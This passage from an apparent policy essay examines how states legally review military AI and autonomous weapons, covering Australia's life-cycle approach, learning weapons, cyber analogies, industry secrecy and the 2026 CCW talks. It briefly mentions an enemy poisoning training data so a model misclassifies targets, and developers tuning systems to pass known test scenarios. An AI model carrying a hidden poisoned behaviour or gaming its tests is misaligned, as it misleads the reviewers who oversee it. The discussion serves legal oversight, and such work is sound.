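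Australia reviews a weapon throughout its life. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, explains the approach in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, before anyone uses the weapon in armed conflict, they decide whether it is lawful. In the governance stage, the weapon is monitored to check that it remains lawful in service.

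Australia's revised guide adds a "functional review" of the software. The defence force planned to try out this review over the following one to two years. Reviewers identify which targeting rules govern each function and what standard the system must meet. They then test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. If they keep the scenarios, they can run them again on a later version and compare the results.

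The table applies all four approaches to the weapon that learns to aim ahead and later to fire closer to civilians than its first reviewers assumed. Only McFarland and Assaad discuss this weapon, so the other answers are inferences from the tests beside them.

| Approach | Learns to aim ahead of a moving target | Learns to fire closer to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| McFarland and Assaad: optimising or modifying | No new review if the legal risk has not risen | New review |
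| Buchan: material change | Probably no new review | Probably a new review |
| Tallinn Manual: significant change | Unclear, since the weapon hits more often | Probably a new review |
| Australia: whole life cycle | Monitoring continues | Monitoring should lead to a new decision on legality |

The approaches mostly agree about the result, but for different reasons. Better aim is hard to call a minor change under the Tallinn Manual's wording, because hitting more targets is an operational effect. A test based on what a weapon does could miss the more dangerous change, firing closer to civilians, because the weapon is still locating and shooting targets. Buchan's approach would probably catch that change, because he wants reviewers to attach conditions to a weapon's use, and a change that undermines those conditions is easy to call material. McFarland and Assaad's test is the clearest of the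 four in this case because it is based directly on legal risk.

Their test is harder to apply than the example suggests. A shot aimed ahead of a moving lorry will land beyond it if the lorry brakes. If the road leads into a village, better aim may endanger people who were safe before. Deciding whether the change is an optimisation therefore already requires a small legal review.

Buchan cites the Australian guide as an example of continuous review, which he thinks Article 36 does not require. In practice, the two approaches may differ less than they seem to. Alongside its monitoring, the Australian Department of Defence requires staff to obtain a legal review of a "materially modified" weapon before it enters service, a threshold much like Buchan's. Even if Buchan is right that the treaty does not demand a full review at every moment, applying his test to online learning depends on the kind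 of monitoring that Australia has adopted, because without it nobody would know that a weapon had changed materially.

Buchan argues that a state must review even an unchanged weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, for example because it joins a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

When a system learns gradually, its changes can also stay below thresholds such as "material" or "significant" even as they add up. A weapon that fires one metre closer to civilians each day never changes significantly from one day to the next, but after three months it fires 90 metres closer. Reviewers can detect this by comparing the weapon with the version they last approved instead of the previous day's version. They need to keep a copy of the approved version and its test results to do this.

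## How has the article been used, and are legal reviews enough?

McFarland and Assaad cite Vestner and Rossi's article five times in their 2023 paper on learning weapons. They engage with its argument only once, when they criticise runtime verification. The other citations support points made in passing, mostly alongside older works.

| Pages cited | What McFarland and Assaad cite them for | How they use them |
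|---|---|---|
| 523–529 | Reviews are formal procedures for checking new weapons before use | Reference, with two older works |
| 533–534 | Lawyers and technologists should work together from the earliest stages | Reference, with two older works |
| 544 | The behaviour of a learning system is hard to predict | Reference, with one older work |
| 544–545 | Runtime verification | Long quotation, then criticism |
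| 553 | Calls to "digitalise" the law of armed conflict | Reference in the conclusion |

Even the long quotation presents Vestner and Rossi as representative of a view that others already held. On joint work, McFarland and Assaad make a weaker version of the argument, that development and testing "blend somewhat" with legal review. They do not discuss the bolder claim that the two assessments become one, or take a position on digitalising the law, an idea Vestner pursued in his 2024 paper on targeting.

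Sari and Evans (2026), two University of Exeter researchers, reach similar conclusions in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* without citing the article. They argue that before a system can verify targets by itself, somebody must translate the law into terms a computer can process. They add that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

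Academic citations are not evidence that any government changed its reviews because of the article. Australia's guide resembles Vestner and Rossi's proposals in several ways, but the article may not be the source of those similarities. Damian Copeland, who has explained the Australian approach, was already calling in 2017 for lawyers and technologists to work together.

### Lessons from cyber weapons

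In their December 2025 post, Vestner and Borgesano discuss cyber weapons, which lawyers already review. Like AI systems, these weapons consist of code that may need frequent changes, and both can be war algorithms.

They first say that cyber weapons that can cause harm and destruction need a legal review, but cyber tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict do not. Software written for civilian purposes needs a review once a state acquires it for use in conflict.

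This clearly covers AI software that flies an armed drone. It is less clear whether it covers Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, because Lavender harms nobody until someone acts on its output. Buchan would review Lavender as a means of warfare. Sari and Evans, discussing a hypothetical system, conclude that a tool that merely informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. On their reading, an army might have no duty under Article 36 to review software that strongly influences whom it kills, as long as a person makes the final decision.

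Vestner and Borgesano also mention "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews", which experts have proposed for cyber tools whose legal category is uncertain. They think states could extend these reviews to AI. This is probably the most useful part of the comparison, since a ministry could review a targeting tool without first deciding whether it is a "means" of warfare.

Defence ministries usually review conventional weapons, but cyber operations often leave less time for a formal review. Germany reviews cyber tools while planning the operation and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano suggest this as a model for AI. It suits a tool built for one operation, because the lawyer knows the target and the circumstances. If an army uses the same AI model in hundreds of operations, a lawyer advising on one strike can judge whether the model suits that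 strike, but cannot test the model again. The German practice would therefore work better alongside a central review than in place of one.

They also recommend borrowing practical aids from cyber operations. Armed forces train and try out tools in simulated environments called "cyber ranges", and could build similar laboratories for AI. Shared toolkits could collect past incidents, hypothetical scenarios and examples of state practice, as the Cyber Law Toolkit does. This would help states that cannot afford to build everything themselves. However, developers who know the test scenarios can tune a system to pass them, so reviewers would need to keep some scenarios secret.

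Some legal conclusions also carry over. A cyber tool that attacks every user of a website, whether combatant or civilian, counts as indiscriminate, and it still would if an AI system launched it.

### Do reviews matter more for AI?

Vestner and Rossi conclude that reviews matter more for AI than for traditional weapons because people increasingly rely on AI. A good argument for this is that when software selects the target and fires, there may be nobody to make up for what its reviewers missed, whereas a gunner who doubts a target can hold fire.

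The argument does not apply to all military AI, because it depends on what the software does. Sari and Evans note that a system for scheduling vehicle maintenance is unlikely to raise any questions under the law of armed conflict. Reviewing such a system matters far less than reviewing a new incendiary bomb.

In July 2026, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja called reviews "essential but insufficient" in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*. Goussac is a lawyer and SIPRI researcher, and Liivoja is a law professor at the University of Queensland. They call reviews essential partly because the law requires them. Like the ICRC, they also derive a duty to review from the obligation to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. They point out that this obligation is not limited to new weapons, means or methods, or to the period before use. It therefore fits decision-support tools, and systems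 that change after release, better than Article 36 does.

Goussac and Liivoja then describe four features of military AI that make reviews less effective. Of these, Vestner and Rossi dealt most directly with reliability, which they called the predictability problem. Goussac and Liivoja give the example of an enemy who manipulates the training data so that a model misclassifies certain targets, but tests under normal conditions don't reveal it. Vestner and Rossi's remedy was verification and validation, which could miss the manipulation as well. Reviewers would also need to know where the data came from and who could have altered it.

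Another feature is iterative development. Companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and keep updating it, but reviews usually happen at a fixed point. Vestner and Rossi's runtime verification partly addresses this problem, because monitoring designed for a system that learns could also detect a faulty update from the supplier.

Armed forces also use AI for intelligence, command and many other tasks, so a review may have to go beyond IHL. Human rights law may apply if forces use a tool outside armed conflict, and the law on self-defence may apply if the tool informs a decision to use force. Vestner and Rossi covered the use of AI in targeting. The 2025 post with Borgesano adds human rights and self-defence, but it excludes cyber tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. That exclusion would be a poor rule for AI if it left such tools without any legal assessment.

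### What companies know and states do not

The remaining feature is the role of industry. A state must review the system, but the company that built it often has the test data and the expertise. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and reviewers' lack of technical knowledge among the obstacles to sharing this data and expertise. They also mention contracts in their earlier post for the Lieber Institute.

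Vestner and Rossi propose monitoring by developers and borrowing from companies' AI guidelines. Both proposals depend on companies' cooperation, and neither gives a reviewer access to data that a company refuses to share.

Sari and Evans describe a further difficulty in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence conducts its first review when it commits money to developing a capability. That worked reasonably well when the ministry specified what it wanted and paid a company to build it. But many companies now develop military AI with private investment and offer the ministry a finished product. Article 36 binds states, so a company that designs an armed drone on its own initiative does not trigger a review until the government supports or buys the project.

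A legal problem found that late may force the ministry to pay for a redesign, restrict the system so heavily that it is hardly useful, or give it up. Sari and Evans fear that officials who badly need the system will be tempted to interpret the law loosely instead.

This is a serious problem for Vestner and Rossi's proposal, because government lawyers cannot join a project at the earliest stage if the government does not yet know about it. Company lawyers are unlikely to do this early work instead, because most British AI companies are small and many have no lawyers of their own. The ministry's main directive on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law, and it tells companies to get their own legal advice.

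Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires of particular kinds of system and then explain this to companies. They suggest giving the job to the legal team that already conducts Britain's reviews. That team has no mandate to advise industry generally and would need more staff.

The state has the most leverage before it signs a contract. It could make a purchase conditional on access to test records and on notice of every update. SIPRI took up procurement at a side event during UN talks in March 2026. According to the event description published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, procurement is the phase when states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

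### Secrecy and trust between states

Goussac and Liivoja also call reviews essential because they can build confidence between states. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win widespread support. States therefore assess their own weapons, mostly in secret.

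Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states explain how they conduct reviews, at what points in a system's life and against which standards, but do not ask them to publish the results. This is a realistic request, and it would help states that want to set up their own procedures. It would provide limited reassurance, because a state can publish an excellent procedure and still not apply it to a particular drone. A state could also publish, without revealing secrets, how many reviews it completed each year and how many ended in conditions or rejection.

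### Questions a national review cannot settle

Goussac and Liivoja doubt that national reviews alone can determine which uses of military AI should be prohibited or how much human involvement the law should require. Reviewers apply existing law and cannot create new rules. Because each state conducts its own reviews, the process also does not produce a common interpretation of existing law. This is their main objection, and it would remain even if reviewers had all the information they needed.

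In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A tank is much less likely to change its status than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and be purely civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it.

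The ICRC presents these limits as additions to existing IHL. It also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating that law. A cautious reviewer might therefore reject such a weapon under current law, while another might approve it for a remote area with no known civilians. Both could have reviewed it carefully, and a better review procedure would not make their governments agree.

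Vestner and Rossi's idea of translating law into specifications makes this problem more pressing. Because the law doesn't set the required level of certainty, each country would choose its own threshold and test its systems against it, probably without public debate.

All of this is consistent with the article's conclusion, since reviews can matter more for AI than for a rifle and still not be enough. Goussac and Liivoja themselves expect states to need reviews whatever rules they adopt, because someone has to apply those rules to particular systems. They also think reviewers' practical experience can inform the negotiations.

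### Legal reviews in the 2026 UN talks

International statements on military AI regularly mention legal reviews. According to Goussac and Liivoja's post for the Lieber Institute, examples include the 2023 political declaration on responsible military AI and the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on the subject.

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In March 2026, a group of government experts discussed a draft that included a paragraph on weapons reviews. That part of the draft opened by describing its measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, asked the experts to delete those words and pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. If the United States and Israel, which are outside the Protocol, joined a new treaty with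 a binding rule on reviews, what is now a policy of conducting them could become a treaty duty.

The group's draft report of July 2026 also required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep these requirements. Such tests would give reviewers much of the evidence that Vestner and Rossi wanted them to have.

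The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. They agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. In November, a conference of the convention's member states ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028.

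A treaty might not cover every system discussed here. The experts' *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target. A tool like Lavender, which recommends targets but does not attack them, would probably fall outside that description, so its legal assessment would still be left to the state that uses it.
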